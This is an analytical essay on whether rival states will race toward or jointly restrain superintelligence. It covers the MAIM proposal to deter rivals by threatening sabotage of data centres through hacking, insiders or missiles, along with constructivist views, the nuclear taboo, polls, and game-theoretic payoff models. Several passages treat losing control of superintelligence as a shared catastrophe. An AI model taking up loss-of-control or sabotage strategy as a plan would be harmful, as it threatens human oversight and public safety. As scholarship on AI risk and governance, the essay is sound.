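Learning can also end cooperation. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, study deals that either party can leave at any time and that favour one of them, though neither knows which. Each party joins if it is hopeful enough, and leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the deal favours the other. Vague terms slow this learning, so the agreement lasts longer.

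Rivals whose strength is changing face a further problem. The reasoning in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* implies that a state that expects to grow stronger has a reason not to accept rules that are hard to leave. In a technology race, both sides may expect to grow stronger, so a short agreement could suit them both. But each might then use that time to prepare to race when the agreement ends.

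### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that danger or treaties will be enough to make rivals hold back. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. They propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, and call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

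A rival's project is a threat whether it succeeds or fails, because a rival that controls a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. A worried state could begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil the rival's AI training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling and power systems of data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder could do little to prevent this. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

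Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of such attacks as a reason not to race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to make them a standing threat. Even a fairly unreliable threat could matter. In the prisoner's dilemma given earlier, if a state racing alone had a one in five chance of getting 1 instead of 12, it would do better to hold back as long as the other side did too.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Deterrence requires each side to know what it must not do. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but no one has agreed on when a company's next AI model becomes a bid for world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should make their escalation ladder clear in advance and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday services. This is at best a partial answer. Their ladder ranks the attacks a state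 might make but does not say which AI projects would provoke them, and they admit that defining the thresholds is one of the "wicked problems" of managing AI.

Progress may also be hard to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that current ways of measuring them are imprecise. A better training method might produce a large advance without any new building that a satellite could photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy because it takes only an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it was keeping to the agreed limits. Spying may be easy now, but a government that took the threat seriously would presumably improve its security first. Hendrycks and colleagues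 concede that the inspectors are still speculative.

Secrecy also causes problems for the saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as an advantage that training often goes wrong by itself, because this hides covert attacks. But a state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A state may also mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

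The most serious objection is that the threat of attack may fail to deter a rival early on and still lead to war later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Cyberattacks alone might not stop a determined project, in which case the threat depends on missiles, and a rival may not believe they would be used until the danger is obvious. Yet Rendall and colleagues also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, once it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

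Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states lower this risk by developing better cyberweapons, so that they do not need missiles, and by building large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These steps would reduce deaths in an attack, but they do less to stop the victim from striking back, and the agreement would depend on both sides keeping it. The proposal is probably most useful as a temporary source of pressure. A state that fears sabotage has a selfish reason to let inspectors in, because they can show that its project isn't worth attacking.

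### Whether the other side will keep to it

Two governments can both be convinced that restraint is best and still race. An American president who fully agreed with *The Manhattan Trap* would still have to ask whether China's leaders agreed with it, and whether they believed that he agreed.

James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states usually have to bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then enforce the one they choose. Repeated dealings make enforcement easier but bargaining harder, because the terms will matter for longer and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Koremenos's short-term agreements may help, since a government loses less by conceding on a deal that will soon expire.

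Institutionalists answer that states can rely on inspections rather than trust. Katzke and Futerman think inspections matter more than any promise, because no realistic penalty for breaking a promise would outweigh a state's interest in survival. States can also divide a large commitment into small steps, so that a state cheated early on loses little and can stop. They might first exchange lists of their largest data centres, then admit inspectors to a few of them, and only later limit what anyone may build.

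This answer is convincing where rivals can discover cheating before it gives the cheater an advantage. A secret fleet takes years to build, so rivals have time to respond. But if one hidden workshop could build the machine from the alien signal in a month, annual inspections would be almost useless. Superintelligence could resemble either case, depending on whether building it continues to require enormous data centres and how quickly a small lead could become a decisive one.

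## The case that beliefs and public mood decide the outcome

The arguments for racing and for restraint both assume that a government already knows which states it fears. Britain has capable AI researchers, but American strategists do not publish plans for sabotaging British data centres. Constructivists think analysts need to explain why states fear some capable countries and not others before assigning payoffs. They attribute the difference to what states have come to believe about each other, which can change while the technology stays the same.

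### Why a friend's weapon is less frightening

Wendt (1995) wrote in *Constructing International Politics* that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The threat therefore depends on more than the number of weapons. Wendt accepts all five of Mearsheimer's realist assumptions about states but denies that they are enough to produce a struggle for power.

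Suppose that, in the earlier payoff tables, A adds to its own payoff B's payoff multiplied by a weight *w*, which is positive if B is a friend, zero if A is indifferent to B, and negative if B is an enemy. In the prisoner's dilemma, when B holds back, A gets 10 + 10*w* from holding back and 12 from racing. When B races, A gets 12*w* from holding back and 1 + *w* from racing. If *w* is above 0.2, holding back is better for A whatever B does, and the dilemma disappears. In the stag hunt, if A is hostile enough that *w* is below −0.8, racing is better for A whatever B does, even though the technology has not changed.

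Game theorists normally take *w* as given, but Wendt asks where it comes from. In his 1992 article, he imagines two parties meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. The other guesses what the gesture means and responds, and the first party interprets that response in turn. After enough rounds, each has a fairly stable idea of the other and of itself in relation to the other.

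Wendt's example is a visit from aliens. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If they arrived in one ship and seemed to say they came in peace, we would probably try to reassure them. Before either gesture, we would be alert but have no basis for estimating the probability of an attack. A realist would advise assuming the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that a mistake is always possible, even between neighbours in a peaceful town, and that no society could exist if everybody acted on that assumption.

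This reply is weaker when the prize might be decisive. People can risk trusting strangers in a town because one bad stranger cannot conquer everybody. But Wendt also argues that treating the aliens as enemies could turn them into enemies. That point still applies, so the worst-case policy carries its own risk.

He also concedes to realism that a single aggressive state can force all the others to arm, because nothing in anarchy protects those that don't. How much damage it does depends on the relations among the others. They can unite against it if they already trust one another; otherwise, each will suspect its potential allies too. Wendt (1999) later described three kinds of anarchy, in which states mainly treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends, and argued that each state must rely wholly on itself only in the first.

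Fiammenghi, defending Kenneth Waltz, answers that realists never assumed all states were hostile. States may differ in character, but unless every other state is pacifist, the others limit what a peaceful state can safely do. For an ordinary weapon, this seems compatible with Wendt's view, since a world with a few hostile states among many friendly ones is tolerable. With a decisive technology, those few hostile states would matter much more, because one of them might get it first.

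Other critics think the story of a first meeting leaves out too much. *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, published by the online international relations publication E-IR, argues that people already have ideas about strangers before anyone makes a gesture. Gestures can also be misread. E-IR recounts that when Columbus reached Trinidad in 1498, he had a drum played and young men dance on deck to invite a canoe closer, but the people in the canoe took it as a hostile act. Governments deciding how to respond to an alien signal would face the same problem with both the aliens and each other, because they would be guessing about the aliens while interpreting each other's behaviour through decades of rivalry.

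Friendship between states also does not guarantee cooperation. British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb, and Americans did not fear a British one, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with anyone, including Britain.

### The taboo on nuclear weapons

Wendt says that his theory does not predict peace. Beliefs can create enemies as easily as friends, so it is hard to find an outcome that would count against the theory. A better test is a case in which beliefs about a technology conflicted with the interests of powerful states and still affected what those states did.

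Nuclear weapons may be such a case. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) shows that many American leaders of the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, as every earlier weapon seemed to have done. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Instead, a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief that such use is wrong, and distinguishes it from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945.

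Tannenwald's argument against a simple realist explanation depends on who wanted the nuclear taboo and when it began. Early in the nuclear era, the United States opposed the taboo because its defence plans relied on being free to use the bomb. The pressure came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. A military stalemate between the superpowers helped, but only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. Vocabulary also mattered. A UN commission grouped atomic bombs with biological and chemical weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", and according to a review by the Arms Control Association, Tannenwald thinks the taboo grew out of this category.

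A rationalist can reply that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is the easiest one for enemies to recognise, so it is a natural place to stop escalation. Tannenwald accepts that the line is useful but denies that it is natural. Armies had small nuclear weapons whose effects overlapped with those of large conventional ones, and someone had to persuade people to treat even the smallest as different in kind from conventional weapons.

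The public may not hold the taboo very strongly. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. A majority put protecting American troops and winning the war first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons. This does not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence comes mainly from leaders, diplomacy and international agreements, but it suggests that restraint could fail in a real war if leaders relied on the public to restrain them.

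The nuclear taboo offers only limited encouragement for restraining an unknown technology. It restrained the use of nuclear weapons, but states kept building them by the thousand. The people who created the taboo could also point to Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the fallout from tests, while anyone trying to stigmatise a machine that nobody has built has only arguments and stories.

### Talking a race into being

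The same reasoning suggests that talk can make matters worse. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. The talk could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it encourages governments and companies to neglect safety and makes cooperation look naive. It could also start a race if one country's officials hear that they are in one and respond with secrecy, subsidies and restrictions on their rival, whose officials then conclude that the race is real.

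Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of the idea in the United States. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limiting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 campaigners against a Californian bill on AI safety testing said it would give China the lead.

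The Chinese documents that Transformer describes have different priorities. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power under central control, as it would probably have to for a large state project.

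Transformer also gives an example of how talk of a race might affect the other side. In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI plan, saying in its first line that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. At an expert conference then under way in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

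This evidence has weaknesses. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent check on his earlier argument. A public plan may not reveal what a government is doing in secret, and a company can race without a government plan. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in reaching superintelligence. The idea of a race also had some factual basis from the start. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the language partly reflects real changes in strategy. One remark at a conference shows that American language embarrassed some Chinese advocates of caution, but not that China's government changed course because of that language.

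A government that believes it is in a race still has to decide what winning means. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials thought the first country to reach AGI might gain an irreversible lead. Several of the Trump administration's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and think the United States wins if the world, possibly including China, runs on American technology. Some of them therefore prefer selling chips to withholding them. Both administrations talked about a race with China, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about chips, its most important component. The word "race" makes joint restraint harder to propose, but it leaves many policy choices open.

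*Against the new space race* objects that comparing AI to the race to the Moon treats progress as a contest only one country can win and pressures governments to regulate less. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the American story of an AI arms race relies on old racial ideas about China. If so, Americans might be quicker to see a threat in a Chinese system than in an identical one from another competitor, as Wendt's example of British and North Korean weapons suggests.

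### Fear of a rival and fear of a technology

A frightened public can make governments more aggressive or more cautious. The Cold War provides cases of both, sometimes in the same year.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did no harm, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) describes how President Eisenhower tried to calm the country while journalists and members of Congress spoke of a national emergency. Within a year the United States had created NASA, set up a new military research agency and put federal money into teaching science and languages. Fear of the Soviet Union also led it to change its law so that it could share nuclear weapons information with Britain again.

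The "missile gap" followed, when American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, but Kennedy's administration still went on to order a force that eventually contained 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false alarm can't explain the full size of that force, because other motives contributed, including rivalry between the armed services and a wish for missiles that could survive an attack.

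Many of the same people were also afraid of fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from such tests in milk and in children's teeth. Campaigners in several countries demanded that the tests stop. In August 1958, less than a year after Sputnik, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing and begin negotiations. These led in 1963 to a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

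Something similar happened in the early 1980s. Ronald Reagan became president when many Americans thought their country had fallen behind the Soviet Union, and he greatly increased military spending. The build-up and some officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war helped create the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 it brought around a million people to a demonstration in New York. That month, Reagan's administration opened talks on reducing long-range weapons.

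In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf examined whether such protests affected American decisions about arms talks from Eisenhower to Reagan. He concluded that they sometimes did. Protest could make a president worry about the next election, help members of Congress who favoured talks to build a majority, or provide ideas or political cover for officials who already wanted to negotiate. In his account, protesters affected whether and when the United States entered talks, but had much less control over what it agreed to.

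After Sputnik, Americans feared what the Soviet Union could do to them, and more American missiles looked like a remedy. But people who worried about strontium in milk feared the nuclear tests themselves, and more American tests would only have added to the danger. Fear seems to push a government towards whatever looks able to remove it. That is usually a stronger position against a rival if the rival is the source of the fear, but it may be an agreement if the source is the technology and one country cannot remove the danger alone.

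This rule of thumb comes from a few well-known cases, which fit it imperfectly. Fear of a rival can also lead to talks if it becomes fear of war, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which helped bring about the 1963 test ban. An agreement may remove the part of the danger that frightened people and leave the rest. The test ban removed most of the fallout from the air and public concern declined, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

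Protest also puts more pressure on some governments than on others. Knopf's mechanisms depend on elections, a legislature and freedom to organise, which the Soviet Union did not have. A realist could argue that movements like the freeze therefore weaken the more open state. But the freeze campaigners asked for a mutual halt that each side could verify, which made their proposal harder to dismiss as surrender.

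Enthusiasm can also be either for beating a rival or for the technology itself. The Apollo programme appealed to a wish to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower appealed to hopes for what nuclear energy could do and proposed an international agency to share it. The same project can shift from rivalry to shared hopes. In September 1963 Kennedy, who had started the race to the Moon, suggested at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go there together, but nothing came of it.

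Public enthusiasm for a technology makes sharing it more attractive, because people want the benefits wherever they come from, but it makes joint restraint less attractive, because a public that expects mostly benefits sees no reason to stop. Optimism about AI, like hostility between governments, can therefore keep a shared danger from holding rivals back.

### What people now say about AI

Polls from 2026 show both kinds of fear in the United States, and fear of the technology often seems stronger. From 22 to 28 June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults on its national panel how important it was for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Leading was extremely or very important to 43%, and not too or not at all important to 22%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership important (54% to 34%).

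Among respondents with an opinion on who was ahead in AI, China was named three times as often as the United States, according to the Pew Research Center, although many respondents were unsure. In 1957 the belief that a rival was ahead caused near-panic, at least among politicians. In 2026 that belief is common, but fewer than half of Americans put great importance on being first. This may be because people see nothing in AI as obvious as Sputnik passing overhead, or because they don't much like what the winner would get.

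Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* supports the second explanation. In its February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% for the better. When the firm made voters choose in April, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

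Question wording probably accounts for some of this. Pew asked about leadership without mentioning a trade-off, while Change Research set leadership directly against safety. A question can also omit any mention of a rival country. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs some of the paper's authors. The result is little guide to what the same people would want if they were told that China was going ahead.

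Sponsors can also have interests. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll with results similar to Change Research's, but the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members AI threatens, sponsored it. On the other side, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* covers a survey asking people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Men gave higher ratings than women, and ratings tended to rise with age. RAND judged that the public's view broadly matched the White House's talk of a race. However, someone can rate leadership highly and still choose safety if forced to choose between them.

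A worried public does not necessarily want an international agreement. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about new data centres in their area, 49% were opposed and 21% in favour. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports growing American concern about AI's use of resources, its effect on jobs and its role in misinformation. National or even local governments can do something about most of these. Nuclear fallout, by contrast, crossed borders, and the effects of losing control over superintelligence would too. Unless voters come to fear dangers that cross borders, their unease may lead to domestic rules but no treaty.

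*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared what people in seven countries want from AI regulation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. International rules therefore have the least support in the two countries whose agreement would matter most. People who thought AI riskier were more inclined to put safety ahead of innovation. Support for international rules was higher among people who favoured working with other countries even if it meant giving up some sovereignty. This would fit the Cold War pattern, in which fear of a technology makes people want it controlled, and their attitudes to other states help determine whether they want to share that control.

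The Chinese public also appears more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Respondents there may also be cautious about criticising a technology that their government promotes. If the difference is real, public pressure for restraint would be weaker in China even if its leaders answered to public opinion as directly as American leaders do.

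Few polls measure fear of a rival and fear of AI in the same people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) could do so. It uses an Ipsos survey from January 2026 of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. The survey recorded general attitudes to AI, opposition to weapons that kill without human control, hawkishness, and trust in the major powers.

### Changing the description

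Researchers can test whether describing AI as a race changes people's minds by giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups. A poll can't show this, because people who already distrust China may be more receptive to the race description.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment on about 2,000 American adults, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read a nationalist message, some read about the risks of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and some read nothing. All then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

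Most of the messages had very little effect. The exception was the warning about an arms race, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read it were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible, whereas other respondents often supported both. The nationalist message did not increase support for investment, which does not fit well with the theory that talking about a race creates one. But Americans in 2018 had already heard a good deal about competition with China, so one more paragraph may have had no effect. The experiment also came before ChatGPT, and opinions about AI may be either firmer or more changeable now.

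Public debate differs from this experiment because people hear both sides. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented people with arguments both for and against using nuclear weapons. Counterarguments cancelled most of the effects. But support still fell when people heard that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Moral and legal arguments had much less effect.

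In both experiments, the message that worked was that people's own country's actions could come back to hurt them. This fits the institutionalist view, because the message appeals to self-interest. It also suggests that a campaign for restraint would do better by explaining why a race endangers the country that starts it than by appealing to the unity of mankind. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts or whether any government would notice it.

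### What stories have measurably changed

Stories might influence people more than a paragraph in a survey does, since people spend hours with stories and remember them for years. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways.

For their study of films about killer robots, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans what science fiction they had watched and what they thought of autonomous weapons. They randomly chose which people to remind of the films first. Those who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The reminder made a difference mainly among people who watched a lot of science fiction. The main result is a correlation, because film viewing was not randomized and people who already dislike the idea of armed robots may choose different films. Cinema has also portrayed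 these weapons as evil for decades, so this is an easy case for finding an effect.

Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), in which they gave some participants parts of dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games* to read or watch and gave others none. Those who had the dystopian material were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that radical and even violent political action could be justified. Neither an ordinary violent action film nor news footage of real protests in Thailand had this effect. The dystopian stories had apparently given people a way to think about justice and rebellion that violence alone, or real events, did not.

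This is the best evidence that fiction can change political judgments, but the judgments were about citizens and their own governments. A film in which governments fight over an alien machine might make viewers more likely either to expect such a fight or to condemn one. The experiments don't show which, and they measured opinions soon after exposure.

The largest natural test was *The Day After*, a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City, which about 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983. In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman used interviews from before and after the broadcast and found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds but had little direct effect on their opinions about defence and arms control. Viewers were already afraid of nuclear war, and the film recommended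 no policy. The network followed it with an interview with the Secretary of State and an expert panel discussion, so viewers heard the counterarguments the same evening. The study has the common weakness that viewers had chosen to watch.

A story that barely changes ordinary viewers' minds might still matter by reaching one powerful person. Reagan saw *The Day After* at Camp David about six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." Admirers of the film often connect this with his later agreements with the Soviet Union, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, but there is no way to know how much the film contributed. In the same diary entry, Reagan wrote that the United States must have a deterrent as well as prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He had opened arms talks the year before he saw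 the film. That autumn he also learned how seriously some Soviet officials feared an American attack, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

Reagan also liked to say that an alien threat would unite mankind. He raised the idea with Gorbachev at their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, and told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced such a threat. The remarks show that he found the idea appealing and expected others to, but they aren't evidence that states would unite. Because no aliens came, neither his claim nor Oxnevad's argument that such a threat would give every government an excuse to arm has been tested. The remarks may have helped the two leaders talk as partners with a common problem, and Wendt thinks gestures of this sort are important. But Reagan made them while the two governments were already trying to improve relations.

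The physicist Leo Szilard offers a striking example of fiction affecting a real technology. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs and a war that destroys the world's great cities. The next year Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a large scale. He applied for a patent and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Long afterwards, he explained that he had known what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

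His explanation is a recollection from decades later, and nobody knows what he would have done without the novel. Physicists who had not been influenced by it also saw the military possibilities of fission after its discovery. Reading Wells also did not determine whether Szilard would favour restraint or a race. Early in 1939 he tried to persuade physicists in several countries not to publish results that could help anyone build a bomb. That summer, afraid that Germany would build one first, he helped draft Albert Einstein's letter urging President Roosevelt to support American research. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them.

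## How the size of the prize and the shared danger change the choice

Szilard had to weigh the danger of a rival with the bomb against the danger of the bomb itself. Game theorists have tried to work out how dangerous a technology must be before that danger outweighs the fear of a rival. A small example shows most of what their models have in common.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Two equally capable states, A and B, each decide whether to race for a technology or to pause, which means developing it slowly and safely.

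- Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe that strikes both.
- A state that races alone gets the technology first with probability 0.9. If both race or both pause, the odds are even.
- Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A catastrophe costs each state *C*.

If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If A races alone, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85%, so A can expect 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*. If both race, that chance falls to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

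| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15*C*, 0.765 − 0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.765 − 0.15*C*, 0.085 − 0.15*C* | 0.361 − 0.2775*C* each |

An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own policy. Mutual pausing is stable when 0.5 is at least 0.765 − 0.15*C*, which means *C* is at least 1.77. Mutual racing is stable when 0.361 − 0.2775*C* is at least 0.085 − 0.15*C*, which means *C* is at most 2.17.

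When *C* is below about 1.77, only racing is stable and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.77 and 2.17, racing and pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 2.17, only pausing is stable, and a state would pause even if it were certain its rival was racing.

If the loser gets 0.5 instead of nothing, perhaps because the technology spreads or the winner shares it, pausing becomes stable at a *C* of only 0.38, and racing stops being stable at 0.58.

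In both versions, pausing becomes stable when the gap between losing and catastrophe reaches 1.77 times the gap between winning and losing. A less decisive prize therefore favours restraint, since the winner gains less by coming first and the loser has more left to lose in a catastrophe.

### When one state's restraint saves nobody

The results change if a second racer adds no danger, so that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do. If B is racing, A can expect 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing and 0.085 − 0.15*C* from pausing. The expected cost of catastrophe is the same either way, so A does better by racing, and mutual racing is stable however large *C* is.

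| | Mutual pausing is stable when *C* is above | Mutual racing is stable when *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Loser gets 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Loser gets nothing, and a second racer adds no danger | 1.77 | no limit |

Whether a second competitor adds danger depends on the technology. In 1942, some physicists worried that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Whether it could was a fact of nature. If it could, a German test would have been as deadly as an American one, and American restraint alone would not have prevented the disaster. But if each project might lose control of its system through its own mistakes, a second project adds a second chance of disaster.

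In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan (2025), a finance researcher, models an AI race whose dangers one state's restraint cannot reduce. He compares a state's payoff from deploying AGI first with its payoff from letting a rival do so. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice between them. He concludes that there is a "suicide region" in which a state deploys AGI even though it expects a net loss, because it expects to lose more if the rival goes first. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it lowers the value of deployment without weakening the motive to be first.

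Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that does not launch a first strike can expect to avoid nuclear war, at least for the moment, so the more destructive that war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Waiting does not offer the same safety if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI.

His conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect is too broad, because it holds only when the rival is sure to go ahead. In the version of the worked example where a second racer adds no danger, mutual pausing is stable when *C* is above 1.77, and a larger *C* makes it easier to reach. For pausing to be the better choice, A must be 91% sure that B will pause when *C* is 2, but only 22% sure when *C* is 10. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help two states avoid a race or agree to end one, even if it would never persuade either to stop alone.

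This explains much of Tan's disagreement with a RAND model of the same race. By his account, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from AI escaping its makers' intentions exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he starts with the race under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* also supports the view that states can cooperate.

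Tan shows that fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to race if a state thinks its own project is safer than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 25% chance, and *C* is 5. Winning the race then reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.5, equivalent to half the prize. Both governments can believe that their own project is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified their haste this way.

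Tan's main remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. His formula sets the share so that the first mover is as cautious as someone who counted both sides' losses. It requires a third of the prize if the expected loss from ruin equals the cost of building the system, and 48% if the loss is ten times that cost. Between states, however, the winner would have to hand over the share after gaining a decisive advantage, when nobody could force it to. The promise is easiest to believe when the prize isn't decisive, which is also when it is least needed.

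### A leader and a laggard

The states in the worked example are equals. Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead, in a preprint of May 2026 about a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state again chooses to race or pause, and the result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, which ranges from nothing to the whole prize;
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with the value of winning safely;
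- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to predict the winner from the gap and the two policies.

The assumed danger is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, in which case its rival's racing does no harm.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

| World | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
| Preemption | Both states race |
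| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The formulas give a much wider range for Trust than the worked example does. If the states are level, uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, pausing and racing are both stable at costs between 1.6 and 8.9. Racing stays stable at such high costs because a state that pauses alone will probably lose to the racer, so its pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

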